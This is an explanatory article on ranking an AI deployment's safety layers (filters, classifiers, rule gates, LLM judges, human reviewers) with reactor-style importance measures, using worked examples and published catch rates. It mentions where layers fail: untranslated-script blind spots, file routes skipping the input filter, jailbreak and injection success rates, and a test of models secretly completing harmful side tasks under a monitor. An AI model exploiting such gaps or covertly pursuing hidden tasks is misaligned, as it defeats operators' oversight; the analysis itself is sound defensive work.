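# Ranking the safety layers of an AI system with importance measures when the layers can fail together

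## Safety layers and the importance measures of reactor risk analysis

Companies that deploy AI systems usually place several safety layers between a harmful request and the harm it could cause. A safety layer is a filter, a classifier, a set of rules or a human reviewer that can stop a harmful request or action. An operator with a limited budget has to decide which layer to improve first and which one is most important to keep working, and these are often different layers. Nuclear engineers have faced the same decision about pumps, valves and power supplies for more than forty years. They use importance measures, which are numbers that express how much of a system's risk depends on one component. Two of these measures, fractional contribution (FC) and risk achievement worth (RAW), also suit AI deployments, provided the operator accounts for layers that fail together.

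### The layers and the case for stacking them

An input filter checks each user request before it reaches the model and blocks requests in forbidden categories. For example, if someone asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the filter blocks the question and the model never receives it.

An output classifier checks the model's answer before the user sees it. If the same person asks the question as part of a fictional story and the model begins to write a laboratory protocol, the classifier can withhold the text.

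A rule-based gate checks each action of an agent (an AI system that operates software tools) against a fixed list of patterns before the action runs. A gate with a rule against deleting production databases stops a command to delete one, whatever reason the agent gives.

Human review passes doubtful cases to a person. For example, an AI agent at a bank might prepare an unusually large transfer, which then waits until an employee approves or rejects it.

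Agents need their own gates because widely used filters such as Llama Guard screen harmful text but do not intercept tool calls, as *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites earlier work that favours checks before execution, since some actions cannot be reversed. Many operators therefore add a language-model judge to the rules. This is a chat model that reads the proposed action and returns a verdict such as allow, warn, block or review.

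A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to catch, and the leak rate is the share that gets past the whole stack. The argument for stacking layers is that their miss rates multiply, which is true only if their misses are unrelated. In that case, if two layers each miss 10%, the second catches nine tenths of what the first lets through, and the leak rate is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If both layers miss exactly the same cases, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and the leak rate stays at 10%.

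Real stacks can fall anywhere between those two figures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Multiplying those rates gives a predicted joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the judges both missed 5.2%. A rule-based gate and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the prediction.

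Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, complain that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". They work through an example by multiplying the layers' miss rates, using invented but plausible numbers. With an input classifier that catches 70% of direct attacks, a model that refuses 60% and an output filter that catches 50%, 6% get through. The same layers do much worse against instructions hidden in a document the model retrieves. The input classifier never sees the document, so adding it lowers the leak rate only from 80% to 76%, and the output filter then brings it to 42%. A layer's worth therefore depends on the attack. In this example, the input classifier and output filter also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

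### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a complex system is to fail. Analysts break the failure into smaller events, assign each a probability and combine the probabilities through a logical structure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study used event trees, which run forward from an initial accident through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees, which run backward from a bad outcome to its causes.

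A fault tree starts with one undesired outcome, the top event. The analyst writes the failures that could produce it underneath and joins them with AND gates, where every listed failure must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) describes the finished tree as an answer to what can go wrong.

A reactor cooling system might have two pumps, A and B, either of which can cool the reactor alone. Both draw electricity from one supply. The top event, loss of cooling, occurs if both pumps fail or if the supply fails. Each of these is a minimal cut set, a set of failures that is enough to cause the top event but would not be if any failure were removed. Failure of both pumps and the supply would also stop the cooling, but that set is not minimal because the supply failure is enough by itself.

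In this example, each pump fails on 3% of the occasions when the reactor needs it, and the supply fails on 1 in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail on 3% of 3% of occasions, or 9 in 10,000. Adding supply failures brings the total to almost 10 in 10,000.

### Fractional contribution and risk achievement worth

A component's FC is the share of the present risk that would disappear if that component never failed. If pump A never failed, only a supply failure could stop the cooling, and the total risk would drop from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Pump A therefore has an FC of 90%.

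RAW is the factor by which the risk would rise if the component always failed. If pump A always failed, cooling would need both pump B and the supply to work, so it would fail on about 301 occasions in 10,000. That is roughly 30 times the present rate, so pump A has a RAW of about 30.

| Component | Failures per 10,000 demands | FC | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | 300 | 90% | about 30 |
| Pump B | 300 | 90% | about 30 |
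| Power supply | 1 | 10% | about 1,000 |

The components rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Money for improvements should go to a pump, because perfecting either pump would remove 90% of the risk, while perfecting the supply would remove only 10%. The pumps' percentages overlap because perfecting either one prevents the same joint failure. Inspectors, however, should watch the supply most closely. It contributes little risk today because it is so reliable, and the whole system depends on its staying reliable.

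The measures were created for those two uses. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) wanted to know how much reactor containment and other safety functions mattered. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (NUREG/CR-3385), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they defined risk reduction worth to rank possible improvements, and RAW to rank features for reliability assurance and maintenance. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) added inspection and the refitting of existing plants to the list of uses, and human actions to the things an analyst could rank. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by what the risk would be if the component were perfect. For pump A it is 10, and FC expresses the same comparison as a share, 90%. Reactor software currently uses the name FC, and Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) discuss its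 calculation in the RiskSpectrum program in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*.

Older measures existed, and analysts still use several side by side. *Importance of Basic Events*, by Haugen and Rausand, dates one of the best known to the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum in 1969. The choice of measure depends on the decision at hand, as Laitonen and Niemelä observe from the Finnish nuclear regulator's perspective in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*.

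The cooling example applies fairly directly to AI. An input filter and an output classifier are like the two pumps, because a harmful request must get past both. A shared blind spot, meaning a kind of case that several layers miss for the same reason, is like the power supply. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of Telugu typed in Latin letters, which neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can parse. One such request defeats both layers, however good each is in English. Reactor analysts knew about this problem before RAW existed. In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) showed that several importance measures agree when failures are independent, but warned that failures in nuclear plants often have a common cause, which a model that assumes independence cannot represent.

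### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Since 2025 several groups have tried to apply reactor risk methods to AI, mostly on a larger scale than a stack of safety layers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for assessing the risks that a general-purpose system poses to society. Assessors start from the system's capabilities, knowledge and available tools, trace how these could lead to harm, and place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity. They use bands because there is too little failure history to compute exact probabilities.

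*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a chain of harmful events begins, the probability that the whole chain succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts supply the estimates, and a simulation combines them into results such as the probability that AI-enabled cyberattacks cause more than a given sum in damage in a year. Such a model can show which step in an attack is the bottleneck, and therefore where a safeguard would help most, which is close to the purpose of an importance measure. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) also borrows from the nuclear industry, but without the probabilities. It uses designs that fail safely, compartments that contain damage, and systematic lists of what happens when each part fails.

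Murray and colleagues describe quantitative risk modelling for AI as still in its infancy, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, find no consensus on the state of the art.

Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why fault trees alone are not enough. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network can't be divided this way. Its decision rules are opaque and change with each round of training, and the system may fail in ways that no analyst included in the tree. This is a strong objection to a fault tree of a model's internals, but a weaker one to a fault tree of the layers around the model, because those layers are separate programs or people whose verdicts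 the operator can log and compare on the same test cases.

Part of the objection still applies there, because many layers are themselves language models, and a vendor can make one much less reliable by replacing it with a new version, which doesn't happen to an installed pump. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge and found that an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered 50 of the 112 batches. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 5, let through 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, let through 21. Yang attributes most of that gap to the change of version.

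### Whether anyone has ranked the layers of an AI system

Searches of research preprints up to October 2026 found no ranking of an AI deployment's safety layers by FC or RAW. The searches did not cover the wider web, and a company may well have made such a ranking for its own use.

*CENTRY* (2026) uses similar mathematics. It divides a system's total risk among three component ratings. Each component's share is its rating multiplied by the sensitivity of total risk to that rating, divided by total risk. Haugen and Rausand list an expression of the same form for reactor components and call it criticality importance. But the components in *CENTRY* are not safety layers, and the shares sum to 1 only if doubling every rating doubles the risk. A stack of safety layers doesn't meet that condition. With two independent layers, doubling both miss rates quadruples the leak rate.

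Yang's measurements are closer to what an operator needs. The stack had one layer of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges. For each of the four possible trios of judges, Yang counted how many of the harmful actions the trio let through were caught by adding another layer. In total, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. A layer's accuracy alone did not predict these results well. An extra pack of cloud-security rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the actions the trios had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns caught 9 of them, although it missed 85.7% of harmful actions when used by itself.

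Yang reports neither FC nor RAW, but the counts are enough to calculate RAW for the full stack of five layers. All five together let through 2 of the 560 actions. Without the rule layer, the four judges let through 19, so the rule layer has a RAW of 9.5. The judges' values are between 1 and 2, where 1 means that removing the judge changes nothing. These values are fragile because the denominator is only 2. If one more action had passed all five layers, the rule layer's RAW would fall to about 7. The values also depend on how referrals to a human are counted. The counts treat a referred action as not stopped. If a reviewer catches every referral, the four judges let through only 5 actions, and the rule layer's RAW falls to 2.5, barely above the 2 of the most valuable judge.

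## Defining the harm, the routes to it and what counts as a miss

Before calculating anything, an operator has to decide how to treat referrals, a choice that made a large difference to RAW in Yang's stack. The operator also has to decide which harm to model, what unit to count in, which routes requests arrive by and which layers each route passes through.

Consider a chatbot with three safety layers: an input filter (F), an output classifier (C), and human reviewers (H), who read the answers that C holds back and decide whether to release them.

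### One harm, stated so that someone can count it

A fault tree has a single top event, so each tree needs one harm. For the chatbot, the harm is that a user receives working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. "Misuse" would be too broad, because it would put a fraud filter and a biology classifier in the same tree, although neither can stop the cases the other is meant to catch.

Developers often write safety claims as yes-or-no statements, such as that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a claim that the probability of cyber misuse harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is at most a stated percentage. The second form gives an assessor a probability to estimate. The paper also separates the probability inside a claim from the confidence that the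 claim deserves. A weather forecaster may predict a sunny day, and past forecasts may show that such predictions are right 19 times out of 20. A leak rate is like the forecast, and confidence in it depends on the test cases, their labels and the structure of the tree.

The more components an argument depends on, the more confident we must be in each one. Barrett and colleagues took a small piece of an argument about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. This is a reason to define the harm as an event close to the safety layers, such as a user receiving the instructions, which depends mostly on verdicts that the operator can log. If the harm were defined as someone growing and releasing the pathogen, it would also depend on laboratory work that the operator will never observe. The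 drawback of the narrower definition is that it treats all leaked answers alike, even though some would help an attacker far more than others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names three catastrophic scenarios for the company's most capable model: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a major intrusion into international financial systems. It also describes two pathways to cyber harm, one in which a malicious person uses the model and one in which the model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. These pathways need separate trees because in the second there is no harmful request for an input filter to catch.

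### Requests, actions or years

The unit for the chatbot is the harmful request, so its leak rate is the share of harmful requests that end with the user having the instructions. For an agent, the natural unit is the action, as in Yang's 560 test cases. A board or regulator may prefer a yearly figure, which the operator gets by multiplying the leak rate by the number of harmful requests it expects in a year. This doesn't change FC or RAW, because the multiplier cancels out of each ratio.

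RAW can make every layer look unimportant when the risk is measured as the probability of at least one leak in a year. Suppose that 100 harmful requests arrive in a year and that each has an independent 2.4% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.976^100, or about 91%. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, no layer can then have a RAW above 1.1. RAW is informative only in a unit where the present risk is far from certain.

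Published figures also come in different units. In summaries of its models' safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reports how often an attacker could mislead an agent with instructions hidden in the content the agent reads. The chance of success within 15 attempts was 83.2% for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for its successor, Haiku 5.5. Entering 7.1% in a fault tree as the miss rate for a single attempt would overstate that rate.

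Some harms take more than one request. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps into a harmful workflow across sessions, accounts and tools, so the company assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns. In biology, it worries less about one answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help tailored to each problem. Banning an account halfway through a campaign can count as a catch if the unit of analysis is the campaign, but if the unit is a request, the ban comes too late for the answers already delivered.

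### The cut sets, and where the reviewers stand

In the chatbot example, F misses 10% of harmful requests, C misses 5% of the harmful answers it reads, and H wrongly clears 20% of the harmful answers that C sends it. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The model itself never refuses, so there are only three layers.

Of 1,000 harmful requests, F stops 900 and lets 100 through. C misses 5 of the resulting answers and flags the other 95. The reviewers clear 19 of those 95. In total, 24 answers reach the user, so the leak rate is

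0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.024, or 2.4%.

The harm gets through if F misses and then either C misses or H clear the answer, so the minimal cut sets are {F, C} and {F, H}. Failure of H means that the reviewers would clear the answer if C sent it to them.

These reviewers never see the five harmful answers that C missed, so they cannot catch them. If C blocked everything it flagged without review, only those five would leak. The reviewers are there to release harmless answers that C flagged by mistake, but they also release 19 harmful ones.

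OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor that has the same structure without people. A fast classifier picks out content about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides which of that content to block. As with C and H, harmful content passes if the first tier fails to pick it out or the second fails to block it.

Suppose instead that C blocks whatever it flags, and the reviewers check every remaining answer before the user receives it. The harm then occurs only if all three layers miss, so the only minimal cut set is {F, C, H}. For every 1,000 harmful requests, C misses five harmful answers and the reviewers catch four of them, so one gets through. Few operators could afford enough reviewers to check every answer. If the reviewers check a random quarter, they catch 20% of the harmful answers that C passes (a quarter of 80%), and four in 1,000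 harmful requests get through.

| What the reviewers do | Minimal cut sets | Leaks per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the answers that C flags | {F, C} and {F, H} | 24 |
| Check a random quarter of the answers that C passes | {F, C, H} | 4 |
| Check every answer that C passes | {F, C, H} | 1 |

An organisation chart would show "human review" in all three cases, and in each the reviewers err on 20% of the harmful answers they read. The cases differ only in where the reviewers sit in the tree. Reading a sample after delivery would prevent none of these leaks, though it might help the operator find a weakness or ban an account. The analysis that follows uses the first arrangement, in which the reviewers depend on C for everything they see.

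### Routes that skip a layer

Those cut sets apply only to requests that meet all three layers. Suppose one harmful request in ten arrives inside an uploaded file, which F does not read. On that route, a failure of either C or H is enough to let the request through. If C and H perform as well there as elsewhere, 24% of the harmful requests in files get through. The overall leak rate is then nine tenths of 2.4% plus one tenth of 24%, or about 4.6%.

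Files carry a tenth of the harmful requests but cause more than half of the leaks. Making F perfectly accurate would not prevent those leaks, because F does not check files. An operator who left the file route out of the tree would underestimate the leak rate and might spend money improving F's accuracy when extending F to files would prevent more leaks.

A list of routes should therefore include every interface, every kind of content that reaches the model, and every class of user with different permissions. The operator then marks which layers each route passes through and whether each of those layers can stop anything on that route. OpenAI gives enough detail to do this for one of Astra's layers, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions.

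| Route to Astra | Does the monitor read the traffic? | Can it pause the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with stored reasoning or a continuous connection | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with neither | Yes | No, it can only raise an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

OpenAI says it leaves this monitor off in the Chat Completions API, an interface through which other companies' software uses the model, because that API does not allow the model to reason and use tools at the same time. This route therefore needs its own branch in the fault tree, without the monitor, even though leaving the monitor off may be sensible because an agent that cannot do both at once is probably less dangerous.

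The choice of model can remove a layer too. OpenAI runs classifiers on the internal activations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not on those of Luna, the cheapest of the three models. Permissions matter even more, because OpenAI relaxes some restrictions for security professionals it has vetted. In OpenAI's tests of how well Astra serves these defenders, the relaxed restrictions raised its completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%. A thief who takes over a vetted account meets the same relaxed layers, and OpenAI's threat model includes such compromised accounts.

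### Miss rates depend on the cases that reach the layer

A layer's miss rate can vary between branches, so an operator can't copy one rate into all of them. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of two test sets, but 52.9% in a third, which covered cloud services and software deployment. The default rules were not written for those areas. The third set has only 87 harmful actions, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

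The wording of requests can matter even more. On OpenAI's usual test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time. It refused only 10.3% of severe biology prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that those prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, but they may be fairly close to what an attacker would send. An operator who expects both kinds of traffic should give each its own branch.

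The interface has smaller effects, and they don't always go in the same direction. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds standing safety instructions, than on the API without them. But in its test of long conversations about election misuse, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately throughout 93% of conversations on the API and 87% on claude.ai.

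Earlier layers also change which cases later ones receive. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are plainly worded and 100 are disguised. F catches all the plain ones and misses all the disguised ones. C, tested alone on all 1,000, misses five, all disguised. Its miss rate is 0.5% in that test but 5% behind F, because only the 100 disguised requests reach it. Five of the 1,000 requests get past both layers, so the leak rate before any human review is 0.5%. Multiplying F's 10% miss rate by C's 0.5% gives 0.05%, which is ten times too low.

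An operator needs both of C's miss rates. The present leak rate depends on how C performs on the cases F misses. F's RAW depends on how C would perform if F stopped nothing, when C would also receive the plain requests. The operator can get only the first rate from the logs of a working deployment, because C never receives the requests F blocks. To measure the second, the operator has to run C on harmful requests that F would have blocked. For now, the chatbot's figures use the same assumed rates in both situations, with C missing 5% and H wrongly clearing 20%.

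### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

A verdict of "review" refers an action to a person instead of stopping it or letting it run. Yang calculates every result under two rules for counting these referrals. The lenient rule counts a referral as a catch, which assumes that a competent person reads every referral in time and never approves a harmful action. The strict rule counts it as a miss, which assumes that there is no reviewer or that the reviewer approves everything. Both rules count "warn" as a miss, because the action still runs. Yang has no data on reviewers to help choose between the rules, and switching from the lenient rule to the strict one raises the miss rate of one judge, GPT-5.5, from 1.4% to 9.8%.

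Everything that C flags in the chatbot example is a referral. Under the lenient rule, the leak rate would be 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. Under the strict rule it would be 10%, as though C and H did not exist. The example avoids both extremes by giving the reviewers an error rate of their own. If they clear a share h of the harmful answers they read, the leak rate is

0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × h).

Setting h to 0 gives the lenient result, and setting it to 1 gives the strict one. The example's h of 20% gives an effective miss rate of 2.4%. In Yang's counts, the GPT-5.5 judge let 8 of the 560 harmful actions run and referred 47. If reviewers wrongly approved 20% of those referrals, the judge's effective miss rate would be (8 + 9.4) / 560, or 3.1%. An operator that has never measured h for its reviewers can calculate the ranking at both extremes. If the order of the layers stays the same, the value of h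 doesn't matter much for the decision.

The value of h has to cover delays as well as poor judgement. If a referral waits too long in the queue and the software then releases it, the harm gets through although nobody approved it. It also matters whether the action is held during the check. When OpenAI's activation classifiers flag possible harm, they pause the answer while a separate check decides. The monitor for Astra's reasoning runs while the agent works, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. If the unit is the action, detecting the harm after the action has run counts as a miss.

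A miss rate also depends on which cases the testers call harmful. For one of Yang's three test sets, an independent annotator relabelled 224 cases without seeing the original labels and disagreed on 31, which the test set leaves out. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably also removes borderline cases, on which the layers might well have done worse.

### What developers publish about their layers

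An operator who builds on a commercial model inherits some of the developer's layers and wants to enter their miss rates in the tree. The 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic report several catch rates, mostly for single layers and on different test sets.

| Model | What the test covered | Test cases | Caught, refused or answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model alone | Severe biology requests | 94.3% |
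| GPT-5.6 family | The two-tier monitor | Challenging biology cases | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6 family | The two-tier monitor | Challenging cybersecurity cases | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model alone | Severe biology requests | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model with its safeguards | SecureBio's harmful biology requests | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The model alone | Harmful coding requests | 84.3% |

It would be a mistake to multiply the miss rates in such a table. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 5.7% of severe biology requests and the monitor misses 5.2% of its own biology cases, so multiplying them gives a joint miss rate of 0.3%. But when SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol and its safeguards together, they refused only 66.2% of the requests they should have refused. This gap shows that the 0.3% figure is unreliable, but it does not prove that the layers fail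 together, because the two results use different requests and SecureBio noted that the answers Sol did give varied in how risky they were.

The monitor's checks on prompts and on the model's answers may also tend to miss the same cases. In biology, OpenAI reports catch rates of 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for answers and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, the rates are 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. OpenAI's table does not define "overall". If it means that the monitor flagged either the prompt or the answer, and if all three figures cover the same cases, independent misses would leave 1.3% of cases uncaught in biology and 5.1% in cybersecurity. The reported overall rates leave 5.2% and 19.4% uncaught. On that reading, checking prompts as well as answers raises the catch rate in cybersecurity by less than one percentage point.

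OpenAI also tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards together against the best universal jailbreak (an attack that works on many different requests) found by its automated search. The attack succeeded on 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and none after further fixes. These results cover the whole stack but only one known attack, and OpenAI does not report how many attempts each layer stopped. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but it gives no rate.

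Anthropic's figures for harmful coding requests measure the model without the extra safeguards in its products. Its summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 describe automated filters meant to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons, but don't give a catch rate for them. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests with safeguards off, and about equal to it with safeguards on.

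Anthropic reports one result that combines a model's own restraint with a monitor. It tested whether models could secretly carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job while an automated monitor watched. In one test, where the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's low rate partly to the model often declining to try and partly to the monitor catching most of its attempts. To rank the two layers, an operator would also need to know how often the model declined and what share of its attempts the monitor caught.

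## Calculating the measures when layers fail independently

An operator can calculate every importance measure from one short equation, given a miss rate for each layer and a list of cut sets. The calculation is simplest if the layers fail independently. Real layers often fail together, but the independent case shows what affects each measure and gives a baseline to correct later for joint failures.

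### One equation for all the measures

Take one layer with miss rate p and hold the rest of the stack fixed. The leak rate Q is then a straight line in p:

Q = a p + b

Here b is the leak rate if the layer never fails, and a + b is the leak rate if it always fails. Laitonen and Niemelä write a reactor's risk in the same form.

We can calculate a and b for the chatbot's output classifier, C, by following 1,000 harmful requests. The input filter, F, lets 100 through. If C flagged all the resulting answers, the human reviewers, H, would clear 20 of them, so b is 0.02. If C flagged none, all 100 would reach the user, so a + b is 0.10 and a is 0.08. C actually misses 5%, so the leak rate is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.024, or 2.4%, as found earlier.

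| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional contribution (FC) | a p / Q | Share of the leak rate that would vanish with a perfect layer |
| Risk reduction worth | Q / b, or 1 / (1 − FC) | Factor by which the leak rate would fall with a perfect layer |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | (a + b) / Q | Factor by which the leak rate would rise if the layer always failed |
| Birnbaum importance | a | Change in the leak rate per unit of change in the miss rate |

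The FC formula follows because a perfect layer lowers the leak rate from Q to b, a saving of a p. If the layer always failed, the leak rate would instead rise from Q to a + b, an increase of a (1 − p). Dividing that increase by Q, and replacing a / Q with FC / p, connects the two main measures:

RAW = 1 + FC × (1 − p) / p

For C, the RAW is 1 + 0.167 × 0.95 / 0.05, or about 4.2. If two layers have the same FC, the one that misses less has the higher RAW.

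Birnbaum importance can also be read as the probability that a component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where this one decides the outcome (Rausand, *Component Importance*). C is critical when F has missed the request (10%) and the reviewers would stop the answer if they saw it (80%), which happens for 8% of harmful requests.

These calculations require a and b to stay the same when p changes. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that analysts can read a fault tree's importance measures as the effects of changing a component because the tree's basic events are independent, and it advises caution when events are not independent. If C mostly missed the answers that the reviewers would wrongly clear, improving C would prevent fewer leaks than we would expect from its FC.

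### The ranking for the chatbot

| Layer | Miss rate | Leak rate if perfect | Leak rate if always failing | FC | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, input filter | 10% | 0% | 24% | 1 | 10 | 0.24 |
| C, output classifier | 5% | 2% | 10% | 0.17 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| H, human reviewers | 20% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.79 | 4.2 | 0.095 |

F ranks first on every measure because it belongs to both cut sets, so no harm gets through unless F misses. C and H have the same RAW but very different FC values.

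The gap in FC arises because 19 of the 24 leaks per 1,000 harmful requests are due to the reviewers and 5 are due to C. If C had flagged its 5, the reviewers would still have cleared one of them, so a perfect C would prevent 4 of the 24 leaks. Perfect reviewers would prevent 19. Preventing the remaining leak would require improving both.

C and H have the same RAW because all 100 answers that F let through reach the user if C flags nothing or if the reviewers clear everything. So although C is a poor place to spend money on accuracy, the operator should guard it against breakdown as carefully as it guards the review process. For example, the operator might rerun C's tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

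Birnbaum importance can also inform a third decision, where to measure more carefully. Rausand suggests calculating the measure from rough estimates, then devoting most of the time to getting good data for the components that score high. In the chatbot, an error of one percentage point in F's miss rate changes the estimated leak rate by 0.24 points, three times the effect of the same error in C's.

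Although no operator can buy a perfect layer, FC is still useful for judging realistic improvements because the leak rate is linear in p. Cutting a layer's miss rate by some fraction lowers the leak rate by that fraction of the layer's FC. If better training halved the reviewers' error rate, the leak rate would fall by half of 79%, or about 40%. If a new version of F missed 8% instead of 10%, the leak rate would fall by 20%. In this case the money should go to the reviewers, even though F has the higher FC.

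RAW needs care when a layer that always fails has a different effect from a layer that is removed. Rausand recommends RAW for judging features that an operator takes out of a system, and the two cases are the same for F but not for the reviewers. The reviewers' RAW of 4.2 describes reviewers who approve everything. If the operator dismissed them and let C block whatever it flags, the leak rate would fall to 0.5%, but there would be more false refusals.

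### Stacks in which every layer can block

If the chatbot's reviewers checked every answer that C passes, an answer would leak only if all three layers missed it, and the leak rate would be 0.1%. Any one perfect layer would stop every leak, so b is zero and FC is 1 for all three. Risk reduction worth is undefined because its formula divides by zero. RAW becomes 1 / p, which is 10 for F, 20 for C and 5 for H. RAW therefore ranks the layers from the lowest miss rate to the highest.

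Darapaneni and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which they multiply three layers' miss rates against direct attacks. The layers miss 30%, 40% and 50% of these attacks, so their RAW values are 3.3, 2.5 and 2, and each has an FC of 1. In such a stack, the importance measures give no information beyond the miss rates. They do when the structure is less regular, for example when one layer refers cases to another, several judges vote, or some requests skip a layer.

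The value 1 / p is also the highest RAW a component can have, as *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows. An unreliable component cannot raise the risk much by failing, because the present risk already includes its frequent failures. This limits the use of thresholds borrowed from the reactor industry. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards quotes a scheme that rates a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance (a close relative of FC) is above 0.1, if its RAW is above 100, or if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 and its RAW is above 2. A layer that misses 1% or more of harmful cases cannot have a RAW above 100, while all three of the chatbot's layers qualify on Fussell-Vesely importance alone, so the scheme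 would not tell them apart. The committee considered such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary even for reactors and said their relation to the frequency of core damage was unknown. In a stack of three or five layers, the order of the layers and the size of the gaps between them are more useful than any threshold.

The formula also implies that improving a layer can raise its RAW. Vrbanić and colleagues start with a single safeguard that fails 10% of the time, so its RAW is 10. Halving its failure rate halves the risk but doubles its RAW to 20. Adding a second safeguard that fails half the time would instead halve the risk while leaving the first one's RAW at 10. Vrbanić and colleagues take the higher value as a sign of over-reliance on one component.

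The chatbot's operator has the same choice for F. It can buy a better filter that misses 5% instead of 10%, or add a second filter that catches half of what F misses. Either way, the leak rate falls to 1.2%. If F then broke down, 24% of harmful requests would get through in the first case and 12% in the second. Adding the second filter is safer, but only if it catches half of F's misses and not just half of all harmful requests.

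Comparing a layer's RAW with the ceiling is also a quick way to check for independence in a real stack where every layer can block. In Yang's tests of agent actions, the rule layer missed 13.9% of the harmful actions, so its RAW would be 7.2 if the layers failed independently. The RAW calculated from the counts was 9.5, which is compatible with 7.2 because it rests on only two leaked actions. The GPT-5.5 judge missed 9.8% when referrals count as misses, so independence would give it a RAW of about 10, but none of the four judges had a RAW above 2. The rules therefore behaved roughly like an independent layer in that stack, and the judges did not.

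### A route around the input filter

F loses its first place as soon as enough traffic avoids it. Suppose that uploaded files, which F does not read, carry 20% of harmful requests instead of the 10% assumed earlier. The leak rate is then

0.8 × 2.4% + 0.2 × 24% = 6.7%.

A perfect F would prevent only the leaks on the direct route, which account for 1.92 of the 6.72 percentage points, so its FC falls from 1 to 0.29.

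| Layer | FC without the file route | FC with it | RAW without the file route | RAW with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0.29 | 10 | 3.6 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| H | 0.79 | 0.79 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The values for C and H stay the same because every request still passes through both, and the extra traffic multiplies all their leak rates by the same factor. H now ranks first for improvement, and F drops to last place on RAW.

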